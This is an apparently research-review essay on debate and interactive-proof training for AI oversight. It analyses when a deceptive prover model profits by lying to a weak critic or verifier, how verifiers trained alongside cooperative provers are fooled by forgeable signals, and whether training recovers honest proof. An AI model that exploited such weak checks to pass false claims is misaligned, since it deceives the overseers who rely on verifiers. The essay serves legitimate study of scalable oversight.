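A critic's mistakes compound as sums get longer. With 1,024 numbers and ten halvings, a critic who picks the false half 90% of the time at each halving catches only 35% of lies, and lying is advantageous if β is above 0.54. A critic who picks at random catches about one lie in a thousand.

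The same rules can reward honesty or lying, depending on the critic. The truth is the prover's best response for every β if the critic has access to the numbers. But against a random critic with β = 0.2, a lie earns 1.05 on average, while the truth earns 1. A deceptive prover that faces this critic at the start of training gains nothing by switching to the truth, at least until the critic learns to pick better.

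The incentive can also be too weak to detect. With β = 0.1 and a random critic, the truth earns 1 and a lie earns about 0.96 on average. Because a single lie earns either 1.1 or nothing, the prover would have to try the truth and average the rewards of nearly 400 lies before the difference exceeded two standard errors.

### Proving that two graphs differ

Some proofs don't need a critic, because the verifier can catch a liar by using its own coin flips. The classic example uses graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other.

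It is easy to prove that two graphs are isomorphic. The prover sends the renaming, and the verifier checks it edge by edge. Proving that no renaming works is harder, and nobody knows a short certificate that does it for every pair of graphs. An interactive proof can do it, however:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the names of that graph's vertices and sends the result to the prover.
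3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. They repeat this k times with fresh coin flips, and the verifier accepts only if every answer is right.

Suppose one graph is a triangle and the other is three vertices joined in a row. The triangle has three edges and the row has two, so the prover can identify any shuffled copy by counting its edges. Identifying a copy of a larger graph may take enormous computing power, which the prover is allowed to have.

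Suppose both graphs are three vertices in a row, under different names, and the prover claims they differ. A shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either one, so it carries no information about the coin. Whatever the prover does, its answer is right with probability ½. The coin flips are independent, so a cheating prover passes k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about one chance in 17 million for 24 rounds.

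The proof depends on keeping the coin secret, since a prover that could see it would answer correctly every time. While it stays secret, all ways of lying work equally well, so a liar cannot improve with practice. With the payoffs from the bisection example, lying is worthwhile after k rounds only if β is above 2ᵏ − 1. For three rounds that threshold is 7, compared with 1/7 for bisection with three halvings and a random critic.

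### Learning to test for isomorphism

*Neural Interactive Proofs* tested whether neural networks can learn such a protocol. The verifier had to decide whether two graphs were isomorphic, with help from provers that were sometimes rewarded for misleading it. The experimenters generated 10,000 pairs of random graphs with 7 to 11 vertices, made half of the pairs isomorphic, and kept a fifth of the data for testing.

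They controlled each player's ability through the depth of its network. Each layer passes information between neighbouring vertices once, so a shallow network can't distinguish graphs whose differences show up only after several passes. The prover had five layers and the verifier two. About 70% of the non-isomorphic pairs needed more than two rounds of a standard comparison test that works in a similar way, which limited how well the verifier could do alone.

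The players learned by independent PPO, in which each player treats the others as part of its environment. PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far one update can change a policy. The experimenters trained each protocol for 5,000 steps with 10 random seeds. The paper describes no pretraining, so the players presumably started from random weights, with no earlier training to deceive.

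The experiment compared four protocols:

| Protocol | Who talks to the verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | One prover, which the verifier can't question | No gain |
| Conversation | One prover, taking turns with the verifier | Near-perfect accuracy |
| Two provers | Two provers with the same goal, which can't talk to each other | No gain |
| Debate | Two provers arguing for opposite verdicts | No gain |

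The experimenters attribute this pattern mainly to the task. In a conversation, the verifier can pick a random vertex in one graph and ask the prover for a similar one in the other. If the prover can find one, the graphs are probably isomorphic. The verifier can't run this test in the single-message protocol, where it can't ask anything, and the test is harder to learn with two provers. The results are therefore weak evidence against debate in general.

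The failures probably have different causes. In theory, a single message can prove isomorphism if it contains the whole renaming, but each message in this experiment was only a pair of vertices, so there may have been no good strategy to learn. More generally, the paper proves that the equilibria of single-message games need not be valid proofs. With two provers, the verifier could have ignored one and questioned the other as it did in the successful protocol, so a good strategy was probably available, but training from a random start didn't find it.

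More data and larger networks both helped in the conversation protocol. Accuracy rose sharply once the dataset reached 10,000 pairs. Larger verifiers could solve the task, and the prover helped most when the verifier could not solve it alone.

Near-perfect accuracy with a trained prover also doesn't show how well the verifier would resist the best liar. The similar-vertex test is weaker than the shuffling proof because two different graphs can contain many vertices that look alike. The best lie is the reply most likely to mislead the verifier. In a short exchange, an experimenter could find it by trying every reply, since each graph has at most 11 vertices.

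### Answers that come with a certificate

A designer can also write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound before any training begins. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, took this approach with greatest common divisors. Their model receives two whole numbers, x₀ and x₁, and states the largest number y that divides both. It also sends a certificate consisting of two more whole numbers, z₀ and z₁, which may be negative. The verifier accepts if

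- y divides both x₀ and x₁, and
- z₀x₀ + z₁x₁ = y.

Any number that divides both inputs also divides z₀x₀ + z₁x₁, so by the second condition it divides y and cannot be larger than y. By the first condition, y is itself a common divisor, so it must be the greatest.

For 212 and 159, the right answer is 53, and the certificate can be 1 and −1 because 212 − 159 = 53. If a prover claims 51, the first test fails because 51 doesn't divide 212. If it claims 1, the first test passes, but the second fails for any certificate because z₀ × 212 + z₁ × 159 is always a multiple of 53. Since only the correct answer has a valid certificate, even the best lie earns nothing.

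Amit and colleagues trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. It started from random weights. They used three methods:

- In transcript learning, the model imitates correct answers with valid certificates.
- Annotated transcript learning adds intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the usual way to compute the certificate.
- In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and certificates and learns only from those that the verifier accepts.

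They tested the models on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answer | Correct answer with valid certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The gain from reinforcement learning is uncertain because the paper gives three different success rates for the starting model: 60.3% in the results table, 40% in the text and 48% in a figure caption. Reinforcement learning was also slow, taking four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor, compared with 100,000 iterations for transcript learning.

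After plain transcript learning, more than a third of the model's answers were true but lacked a valid certificate. The verifier rejects these just as it rejects lies, so a rejection doesn't show that a model was lying. A deceptive model that can't write valid certificates also gains nothing by switching to true answers. A recovery test should therefore record whether answers are true as well as whether the verifier accepts them.

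The starting policy matters most in the reinforcement learning stage. The gradient of the acceptance rate is the average of A × ∇log π, where π is the probability that the model gives to what it wrote, and A is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 otherwise. If the verifier rejects everything, the gradient is 0 and the model never changes. Amit and colleagues therefore require a starting model that can already prove some of its answers. They used transcript learning to train one on honest proofs, so their reinforcement learning began from close to the opposite of a deceptive start.

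If the model were instead trained to claim twice the true divisor every time, the verifier would reject every answer, and the model would go on lying. Even with a verifier that no lie can fool, training works only if valid proofs are in the model's support, the set of actions to which it gives more than zero probability, and are likely enough to turn up. If the model wrote a valid proof once in a million attempts, batches of 2,048 attempts, the size used in the experiment, would produce one about every 490 batches.

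Transcript learning doesn't have this problem, because the training data supply the true answers. True answers are easy to get for greatest common divisors, which Euclid's algorithm computes quickly, but not for the questions that debate is meant to settle.

Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning converges, on average, to a model that can prove nearly all its answers. The proof assumes that the training objective is concave, so training can't get stuck at a lesser peak. This assumption doesn't hold for neural networks in general. Amit and colleagues leave the convergence of the reinforcement learning method to future work.

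### Language-model agents as provers

The same kinds of proof are now used to test large language models. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 problems in which an agent plays the prover against a fixed verifier program. In 36 problems the agent sends a single certificate, in 40 it exchanges messages with the verifier over multiple rounds, and in 24 it uses practical verification tools such as the proof checker Lean. The agent can write and run code, and it has ten minutes and one attempt.

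In the multi-round problems, a false claim would pass with probability below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. One family of problems uses the graph non-isomorphism proof with 24 rounds. Another, sum-check, proves the value of a large sum without the critic that bisection debate needs.

In sum-check, the numbers come from a formula with m variables, each of which can be 0 or 1, and the prover claims their total. Each round deals with one variable:

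1. The prover sends a polynomial in that variable. Its values at 0 and 1 are supposed to be the totals of the two halves.
2. The verifier checks that these add up to the current total.
3. The verifier picks a random value r for the variable from p possible values. The polynomial's value at r becomes the new total that the prover must defend.

After m rounds, the verifier evaluates the formula itself at the random values. A liar has to send a false polynomial at the start, and it escapes only if a false polynomial agrees with the true one at the random value. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d values, so this happens with probability at most d/p in each round and md/p overall. In the benchmark, m is at most 400, d is at most 5 and p is 2⁶¹ − 1, so the best lie succeeds with probability less than 2⁻⁵⁰.

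A random critic in bisection debate usually misses the lie because the error is in one half and the critic has to choose between them. In sum-check, the random value mixes the two halves, so almost any value carries the error forward. Unlike bisection debate, sum-check requires a formula that the verifier can evaluate at arbitrary values.

Of the ten models that Shu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6-Sol did best, solving 62 of the 100 problems and 24 of the 40 multi-round ones. Claude 5 Opus solved 59 and 18, and Kimi K3 came last with 22 and 3. Over three separate runs, GPT-5.6-Sol solved an average of 21 multi-round problems.

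Many failures had little to do with the mathematics. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 16 multi-round problems in the main run, though it had found the right method in 8 of them. Practical errors, such as malformed messages or losing track of the exchange, occurred in 44% of its failures and 58% of the failures of GPT-5.6-Terra, a weaker model. Advice about running the protocol raised Terra's score from 9 to 14 out of 40. General hints about the mathematics left the score at 9. Explaining how each problem was built and giving a strategy for solving it raised the score to 22.

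Such mistakes would matter in a debate because they reduce the expected reward for honesty. The bisection calculation assumed that the judge always accepts the truth. Suppose instead that an honest prover completes its proof with probability h. Lying then has a higher expected reward than honesty when (1 − c)(1 + β) > h. With h = 0.6, which is GPT-5.6-Sol's multi-round success rate, and no bonus for lying, a liar who avoids such mistakes does better than an honest prover whenever the critic catches fewer than 40% of lies. The benchmark's verifiers catch nearly every lie, so honesty would have the higher expected reward there, but a debate with a weak critic would be less safe.

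Shu and colleagues used ordinary released models as the starting policies in this study and gave them no further training. Every claim the agents had to prove was true, so the scores measure how well a model can carry out an honest proof, not how a deceptive model would behave.

Shu and colleagues also propose a version they have not yet scored. The agent would get two sessions on the same problem, one for a claim and one for its opposite, and would earn credit only if exactly one verifier accepted. Experimenters could learn the true answer from which session was accepted, even if they didn't know it beforehand. A recovery test could use the same two verifiers but let the prover choose which claim to defend, which would give a deceptive model the chance to lie.

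## The one-bit channel, where recovery can be proved

Anil and colleagues proved that in the one-bit game, under certain conditions, gradient descent takes the players from almost any start to honest proof. They also proved that the outcome reverses if the prover takes the verifier's reaction into account. For the arithmetic and graph games, researchers can calculate the best lie but have no such theorem about training that starts from a misleading prover.

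### The channel

The game takes its name, the binary erasure channel, from a model in information theory in which a transmitted bit arrives either intact or as a blank. In the game, the prover decides whether to blank out the bit, and its objective is to get the verifier to guess 1 whatever the bit is.

If we treat all the blanks as one token, two numbers describe the prover:

- a is the probability that it sends token 1 when x = 1
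- b is the probability that it sends token 0 when x = 0.

A silent prover, which sends only blanks, has a = b = 0. At the honest equilibrium a = 1, but b can take any value below 1, because a verifier that accepts only token 1 rejects both token 0 and blanks. The prover therefore has to report the value of x only when x = 1.

The prover can't lie outright in this game, because it can't send token 1 when x = 0. At worst, it withholds the proof when x = 1 and sends blanks when x = 0, so the verifier has to guess. A nearly silent prover is therefore the closest this game comes to a deceptive start.

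The verifier gives each token a value q, the probability that it will guess 1 on seeing that token. If a fraction s of a token's appearances come from x = 1, the verifier's best value is

q = (s + λ)/(1 + 2λ),

where λ is a small smoothing constant that keeps q away from 0 and 1. Without smoothing, the verifier would give token 0 a value of exactly 0, and the prover's loss for sending it would be infinite.

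### Two theorems with opposite outcomes

The paper's Theorem 4 covers the simultaneous game, in which neither player commits first. If the prover starts with a positive probability of sending every allowed token, and both players follow gradient descent at "reasonable learning rates", the prover ends up always sending token 1 when x = 1. The verifier ends up accepting only token 1, apart from a small error due to the smoothing. The proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so it has always adjusted to the prover's current behaviour before the prover's next step.

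The honest equilibrium's basin of attraction therefore includes starts arbitrarily close to silence. This is a recovery result, but the only bad behaviour it covers is withholding information.

In the game where the prover moves first, play from the same starts ends with the prover sending only blanks, whatever the learning rates (Theorem 5).

The verifier behaves identically in the two proofs, but the prover computes its gradient differently. In the simultaneous game, the prover treats the verifier's current values as fixed, while in the prover-first game it accounts for how those values will change in response.

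### One gradient step from near-silence

A worked example makes the difference visible. The numbers are original calculations from the formulas in the proofs.

Take a prover that sends blanks 99% of the time, so a = b = 0.01, and set λ = 0.05. Token 1 comes only from x = 1, so the verifier gives it a value q₁ of 1.05/1.1, or about 0.95. Token 0 gets a value q₀ of about 0.05. Blanks come equally often from both inputs, so their value q₂ is 0.50. The prover's loss, added up over the two inputs, is

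L = −a log q₁ − b log q₀ − (2 − a − b) log q₂.

In the simultaneous game, the gradient on a is log q₂ − log q₁, or about −0.65. Because this is negative, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 raises a from 0.01 to about 0.0106. The gradient on b is log q₂ − log q₀, or about +2.40, so the same step lowers b to about 0.0076. The prover now sends more proof when x = 1 and makes fewer admissions when x = 0.

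This process reinforces itself. As the prover sends token 1 more often, a larger share of the remaining blanks comes from x = 0, so the verifier trusts blanks less. That strengthens the prover's incentive to send token 1.

In the prover-first game, the prover counts the verifier's falling trust in blanks as a cost, because it relies on blanks when x = 0. This adds a term to the gradient on a:

z = (1 − b)/(1 − a + λ(2 − a − b)).

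Here *z* is about 0.91, so the gradient becomes −0.65 + 0.91 = +0.26, and one step now lowers *a* to about 0.0097. The full gradient is *z* − log(1 + *z*), which is positive whenever *z* is positive, so *a* falls from any start that the theorem covers.

The table shows the gradient on a at three points, with b held at 0.01:

| a | Verifier's value for a blank | Gradient, simultaneous game | Gradient, prover-first game |
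|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.65 | +0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | −1.00 | +0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | −2.86 | +13.64 |

In the simultaneous game, the pull towards honesty is strongest near the honest equilibrium, so a prover that deviates slightly returns to it. In the prover-first game, even a prover that sends the proof 99% of the time goes back to silence.

Training reaches the honest equilibrium in the simultaneous game only because the prover doesn't anticipate how the verifier will respond. The prover's loss rises from about 1.40 at the near-silent start to 3.14 at the honest equilibrium. Each step reduces its loss against the verifier's current values, but the verifier then adjusts and more than cancels the gain. A prover that could foresee those adjustments would do better to stay silent.

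### A prover that never sends the proof

The theorem doesn't cover a prover with a = 0. Such a prover never sends token 1, so the verifier gets no data about that token. The formula for q₁ is then undefined, because s is 0/0, and the verifier's value for token 1 stays where it started.

Suppose that untested value is 0.30 and the value for blanks is 0.50. The gradient on a is log 0.50 − log 0.30, or about +0.51, which discourages sending the proof, so a stays at 0. If the untested value is 0.70, the gradient is about −0.34 and a starts to rise. The verifier then sees token 1, learns that it always means x = 1, and recovery proceeds as before. The outcome therefore depends on an arbitrary guess that the verifier has had no chance to correct.

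Even the lucky case requires the prover to estimate how the verifier would react to a token the prover has never sent. The prover could do this in the paper's experiments because the training method passed gradients back to it from the verifier. A prover that learns only from the rewards for its own messages would stay silent in both cases.

However, the silent equilibrium is fragile. If the prover even occasionally sends token 1 by accident, a fast verifier will learn what the token means, and the theorem applies again.

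### How far the proof reaches

The proof requires that the prover be unable to send token 1 when x = 0. If it could, token 1 would carry no more information than a blank, and no verifier could be both complete and sound.

The proof also has a gap in how it handles blanks. It merges them into a single token, on the grounds that they are all the same to both players. This is exact if the prover uses every blank equally often, but a misleading start might not meet that condition. For example, the prover could use one blank mostly for x = 1 and another mostly for x = 0, and the verifier should then value them differently. Honest proof may well win from those starts too, since token 1 is still the best evidence available, but the current argument doesn't cover them.

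A more serious limit is that the theorem adjusts the probabilities a and b directly, whereas training a neural network adjusts its weights. A network usually turns raw scores into probabilities with a softmax function. For a choice between two tokens, the gradient on the score is the gradient on a multiplied by a(1 − a). At a = 0.01, a gradient of −0.65 shrinks to about −0.0064, so a prover that starts very close to silence may take a long time to recover. The two inputs also share weights, so a change that makes the prover more honest when x = 1 can alter what it sends when x = 0. The theorem rules out this interference by adjusting a and b independently.

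Convergence results for larger models give less information about where training ends up. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026) describes a method that alternately trains a language model to generate answers and a verifier to decide when to challenge them. Under technical assumptions, the training path comes to follow the differential equation given by the two players' gradients. This result alone doesn't establish whether the path reaches an honest equilibrium, a dishonest one or none.

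### Eight orders of play

The contrast between the two theorems is part of a wider comparison by Anil and colleagues, who considered the possible orders of three events: the prover chooses its strategy, the verifier chooses its strategy, and the players learn which problem they face, including its answer. For a neural network, choosing a strategy means settling on the weights. There are six orders if the players choose one after the other, and two more if they choose at the same time.

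For each order, they asked whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol. A designer wants both to be true. If only the first is true, training can fail by reaching an equilibrium that isn't a complete and sound protocol.

| Order of events | Every good protocol is an equilibrium | Every equilibrium is a good protocol | What goes wrong |
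|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players together, problem | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | The prover floods the channel with noise |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, both players together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
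| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier knows the problem before it chooses a strategy. If the only question it faces is whether 91 is prime, it can adopt the rule "always answer no" and make no mistakes without learning to check proofs. To avoid this, one verifier has to handle many problems it hasn't seen in advance.

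When both players choose at the same time, they can get stuck in the silent equilibrium, which Anil and colleagues call a coordination problem. Their Theorem 3 shows that a complete and sound protocol is always an equilibrium, but the silent equilibrium shows that not every equilibrium is complete and sound. Theorem 4 shows that gradient descent avoids the silent equilibrium on the one-bit channel, provided that the prover isn't completely silent at the start.

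A prover that commits first prefers messages that contain no information. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the political tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true. Reaching an equilibrium of a prover-first game is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having a good protocol (Theorem 1).

This result depends on the logarithm in the prover's loss. On the one-bit channel, once the verifier has adjusted to the prover, its average probability of guessing 1 is one half whatever the prover sends. A prover rewarded with the probability itself would therefore do equally well with silence or honesty. The logarithm penalises confident rejections so heavily that silence becomes the better choice. Changing the reward from one form to the other may therefore change the equilibrium.

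The two orders with no failure both have the verifier commit before anyone knows the problem. By Theorem 2, the equilibria of these games are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If the verifier gives any weight to a rule that rejects some provable truth or accepts some falsehood, it loses something on at least one problem. If it committed to a complete and sound rule instead, the prover would respond with correct proofs and the verifier's loss would be zero, so the flawed rule can't be part of an equilibrium.

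In the debate game of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the proof works only if the prover commits to a strategy first. A prover that always answers correctly can do this safely because it wins against any opponent. To expose a dishonest prover, the researchers build an opponent by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which requires the prover's strategy to be fixed already.

### Learning speed and order of play

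An experimenter can approximate an order of play by making one player learn faster than the other. In a leader-follower game, the follower always plays a best response, so the natural choice is to make the follower learn faster than the leader. *Neural Interactive Proofs* therefore calls for a fast prover when the verifier is supposed to lead, but Theorem 4 assumes a fast verifier.

The two recipes are for different equilibria. The recipe in Theorem 4 reaches an equilibrium of the simultaneous game because the prover ignores the verifier's reactions. If a prover facing a fast verifier took those reactions into account, the players would be playing the prover-first game and would end in silence.

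Besides a difference in speed, the verifier-first recipe requires the verifier's update to correct for how the prover will respond. Computing this correction exactly is impractical for a large prover. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) approximates it with less computation but may fail to converge. Even the exact method is guaranteed to converge only locally, from starts near an equilibrium. Anil and colleagues likewise show only local convergence for the verifier-first orders on the one-bit channel. The orders with the best equilibria thus have a weaker guarantee of recovery than the simultaneous game, whose equilibria include a bad one.

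### What the networks learned

Anil and colleagues trained small neural networks on the channel with 16 tokens. They used the simultaneous game because the leader's gradients take a lot of computation. This is a reasonable shortcut, since every equilibrium of the verifier-first game is also an equilibrium of the simultaneous one. They then checked whether the verifier could withstand a stronger attack.

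The verifier took five training steps for each step by the prover, broadly as Theorem 4 assumes. It soon learned that token 0 means x = 0, and by about iteration 400 it had learned the honest protocol. For comparison, the researchers trained other verifiers with a cooperative prover, whose objective was for the verifier to give the right answer.

They repeated the comparison on FindThePlus, the picture task in which the prover tells the verifier where to look. Each picture is a 10 × 10 grid with one 3 × 3 plus sign in one of two colours, and the verifier takes four glimpses of the grid.

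The table shows how the frozen verifiers fared against two attacks, a prover trained to fool them and directly optimised messages.

| Task | Prover during training | True claims accepted | False claims rejected, trained prover | False claims rejected, optimised messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Always wants a yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Channel | Cooperative | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| FindThePlus | Always wants a yes | 100% | 100% | 99% |
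| FindThePlus | Cooperative | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's tables label the rejection figures "precision" (the share of accepted claims that are true), but its captions call them specificity (the share of false claims that the verifier rejects). Only specificity makes sense. Half of the claims are true, so a verifier that accepts all the true ones has a precision of at least 50%, even if it also accepts every false one.

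The zeros mean the attacks fooled the cooperatively trained verifiers every time. A cooperative prover and its verifier can agree on any signal, such as a particular blank that means x = 1. The pair answers perfectly, but a prover whose goal is a yes can send the same blank when x = 0. The verifier never learned to require token 1 because its training never penalized it for accepting a blank.

This would have been a good starting point for a recovery test. The researchers had verifiers that relied on a forgeable signal and provers that had learned to exploit them. They could have unfrozen the verifiers and trained both players together to see whether honest proof returned, but the published experiments end with the attack. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a later scheme, with "translator" models as the provers, that also leaves recovery untested.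 The models in training restart from their original versions every round, so no misleading habit carries over from the round before.

The successful runs are also weaker evidence about learning than they appear in the table. On the channel, the researchers trained until the verifier scored perfectly and then stopped, so the results don't show that the players would have stayed honest. They also found that the choice of optimiser, a large batch and a wide network were all "crucial". Theorem 4 has no such conditions, which suggests that its guarantee doesn't carry over directly from adjusting probabilities to adjusting network weights, even in a one-bit game.

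The FindThePlus figures come from the best of four random starts. Because performance fluctuated throughout training, the researchers took the figures from the point where the verifier did best against optimised messages. They also pretrained the prover to recognise the plus sign's colour, which made its early messages more informative than those of an ordinary random start, let alone a silent one. So the experiment shows that these networks can reach a robust protocol, but not that they do so reliably or stay there.

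FindThePlus is relevant to the conflicting recipes because its learning speeds changed during training. The two players began with one step each, and whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75% for 20 steps in a row, the researchers gave the prover more steps, up to 15 for each verifier step. In general, they found that extra verifier steps help early in training, when the verifier might otherwise ignore the prover, and that extra prover steps help later, when a nearly robust verifier still has weaknesses to find. A recovery experiment may need the same switch, because a silent start calls for extra verifier steps and a prover that already lies well may call for extra prover steps.

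### Verifiers that sometimes make mistakes

Theorem 2 assumes that a perfect verifier exists, one that follows a fixed rule and never errs if the prover cooperates. The one-bit channel has such a verifier, but many useful proofs don't. In the graph non-isomorphism proof, for example, a liar has a small chance of guessing every coin flip. *Neural Interactive Proofs* points out that interactive proofs get much of their power from allowing this small chance of error. If the verifier can never accept a false claim, interactive proofs are limited to problems in NP, where every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly.

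The paper therefore uses a looser standard, under which a protocol is valid if its completeness error and soundness error add up to less than 1. The completeness error is the highest probability that the verifier rejects a true claim from the honest prover, and the soundness error is the highest probability that it accepts a false claim from any prover.

Proposition 7 shows that Theorem 2 fails under this standard. In some single-message games, a valid protocol exists, but being a verifier-first equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity.

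A small example shows that a protocol can be valid without being an equilibrium. The input is a number from 0 to 3, and the prover claims that it is odd. The verifier always accepts message 1, accepts message 2 with probability 5/8 and message 0 with probability 3/8, and never accepts message 3. The rules prevent the prover from sending message 1 for an even number. Suppose the prover sends 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. Every true claim passes, and no false claim can pass with probability above 5/8, so the protocol is valid. But when the number is 2, the prover can raise its chance of success from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending message 2 instead, so the protocol is not an equilibrium. It is still valid because validity limits how often the best possible lie can succeed, whether or not the prover currently uses that lie.

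An equilibrium doesn't guarantee validity, because the verifier minimises its average loss. If one kind of problem is very common, the verifier may do best overall by judging that kind correctly and accepting too many false claims about a rarer kind. Its average loss can then be low even though a liar who picks a problem of the rarer kind will usually succeed.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* repairs the game by letting the players hold a conversation and by replacing average losses with worst-case ones. The verifier minimises e₁ + e₀ and the prover minimises e₁ − e₀, where e₁ is the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and e₀ is its highest on any false claim. Theorem 8 in that paper shows that, with these changes, a protocol is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium.

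The repaired game is harder to train, because a sample of ordinary problems may not include the worst one. The paper suggests adding an adversary that searches for the problems on which the verifier does worst. In a toy game with few possible inputs, an experimenter can check them all. Theorem 8, like Theorem 2, only identifies the equilibria, and neither paper extends the recovery guarantee of Theorem 4 to verifiers that sometimes make mistakes.

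## When the opponent does not punish the lie

The recovery theorem for the one-bit channel relies on a verifier that learns from true labels and quickly stops trusting uninformative tokens. In a debate with a frozen judge, only the critic can make a lie unprofitable. Lechner and colleagues built a tiny debate in which one critic defeats a lie in the first round and another lets it win forever, even though both critics are optimal by the usual standard.

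### A lie that wins every round

The debate repeats one question for T rounds. In each round, the prover states a label, 0 or 1, and sends a one-bit argument called a certificate. The critic sees both and replies with one bit. The judge then announces a label, and the prover wins if the two labels match.

Suppose the true label is 1 and certificate 0 is binding, meaning the critic's reply can't change the verdict. If the prover sends certificate 1 instead, the judge announces whatever bit the critic sent. At the start, neither player knows which label is true or which certificate is binding.

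| Prover's certificate | Verdict if the critic replies 0 | Verdict if the critic replies 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (binding) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The game has an honest equilibrium in which the prover states 1, sends certificate 0 and always wins.

Now suppose the prover starts with label 0 and certificate 1. An echoing critic replies with the prover's own label, so the judge announces 0 and the prover wins. Because the prover never loses, it keeps its strategy and gives T false answers. An opposing critic replies with the other label, so the judge announces 1 and the prover loses immediately.

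What happens next depends on how the prover learns. In the proof, the prover keeps a combination of label and certificate as long as it wins. After a loss, it discards that combination for good and picks another at random.

Theorem 9 covers a prover whose first combination is also random. Against the echoing critic, the prover gives at least T/4 false answers on average, because one time in four it starts with the lie that never loses. Against the opposing critic, it gives at most 1.5 on average. Both bounds are loose. An original calculation gives exact averages of T/3 + 1/6 and 1, or about 334 false answers against 1 over 1,000 rounds. The prover facing the echoing critic loses an average of only a quarter of a round in total, so its reward gives almost no sign of the problem.

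### Why echoing counts as optimal

In earlier debate theory, a player's score is its worst-case loss, the number of rounds it loses against the hardest possible opponent. For the critic, that opponent is a prover that always states the truth with a binding certificate. Every critic loses all T rounds to this prover, so all critics, including the one that echoes, tie for best.

Lechner and colleagues instead propose regret, which leaves out losses that nobody could have avoided. They call a round irrefutable if the prover states the true label and argues so well that no reply can change the verdict. If U rounds are irrefutable, the critic's regret is its losses minus U. Against the deceptive start above, the echoing critic has regret T. The opposing critic has zero regret against any prover. The prover's regret equals its losses, because a prover that knew the judge could win every round.

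The two regrets together limit the number of false answers:

- Irrefutable rounds contain no false answers, so there are at most T − U of them.
- Exactly one player loses each round, so T is the sum of both players' losses.
- The number of false answers is therefore at most the prover's losses plus the critic's losses minus U, which is the sum of the regrets.

This result ranks critics but doesn't describe how they learn. Within a round, U doesn't depend on the critic's reply, so the same reply minimises both loss and regret. The lie is safe only if the critic never tries opposing it, because a critic that tried both bits against the lying prover would win only by opposing the lie, and ordinary reward would teach it to do so.

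Language models show similar behaviour. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) identifies "trivial agreement", in which the opponent concedes, as the characteristic failure of training a model to disagree with itself. Its method excludes questions that the starting model nearly always or nearly never gets right, because opposition achieves little on those questions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), most failed decisions by critics and judges came from accepting the proposer's breakdown of the problem or treating its claims and examples as verification. The paper recommends rewarding checks that could prove an answer wrong, rather than disagreement in general.

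*MADA-RL* (2026) gives its critic a reward that resembles regret. The reward subtracts a baseline that depends on how often the answering models were already right, so the critic gains most by being right where they failed. Unlike debate, the method needs true labels.

### Five critics a liar might meet

If a deceptive prover recovers, the critic may be the reason. The table gives the average number of false answers in the game above for five critics that don't learn. These averages are original calculations for long runs in which the prover follows the keep-or-discard rule.

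| Critic | Reply | Deceptive start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | The true label | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Opposing | The opposite of the prover's label | 1.5 | 1 |
| Untrained | A coin flip | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Echoing | The prover's label | T | T/3 + 1/6 |
| Deceptive | The false label | T | T/2 |

The untrained critic does surprisingly well because the lie loses half the time and this prover drops it after one loss. In a longer game, such as the bisection debate, the untrained critic would do much worse.

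The deceptive critic protects the lie and also defeats the truth whenever the prover states it without the binding certificate, so from a random start it produces more false answers than the echoing critic does. An experimenter who ran only the deceptive start couldn't tell the two critics apart.

Many debate experiments start with the same model in both roles. Kenton and colleagues, for example, train one set of weights as both prover and critic, so making that model deceptive would change the critic too. The critic might still attack the prover's lies, because it earns reward when the judge rejects them. A model trained to win by any means would probably attack them, but one that consistently defends a particular falsehood might not. A recovery test should therefore set the starting prover and critic separately, and run the deceptive prover against honest, untrained and equally deceptive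 critics.

Kenton and colleagues wrote two prompts for their critic that roughly match the first two rows. Under one, the critic had to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws. Under the other, it had to present the strongest evidence against the solution. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew long and it won on almost all prompts, because the judge favoured long replies. A critic like that punishes true claims as well as lies, so the prover gains little by becoming honest.

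### Opposed debaters and the easy question

Minimising regret doesn't guarantee learning either. In the example for Theorem 10, the debaters face one easy question, e, and an endless supply of hard ones. On e, the judge announces the true label whatever the debaters send. On each hard question, the true label is 0, but the prover must guess which of two certificates is binding. If it guesses wrong, the critic can make the judge announce 1.

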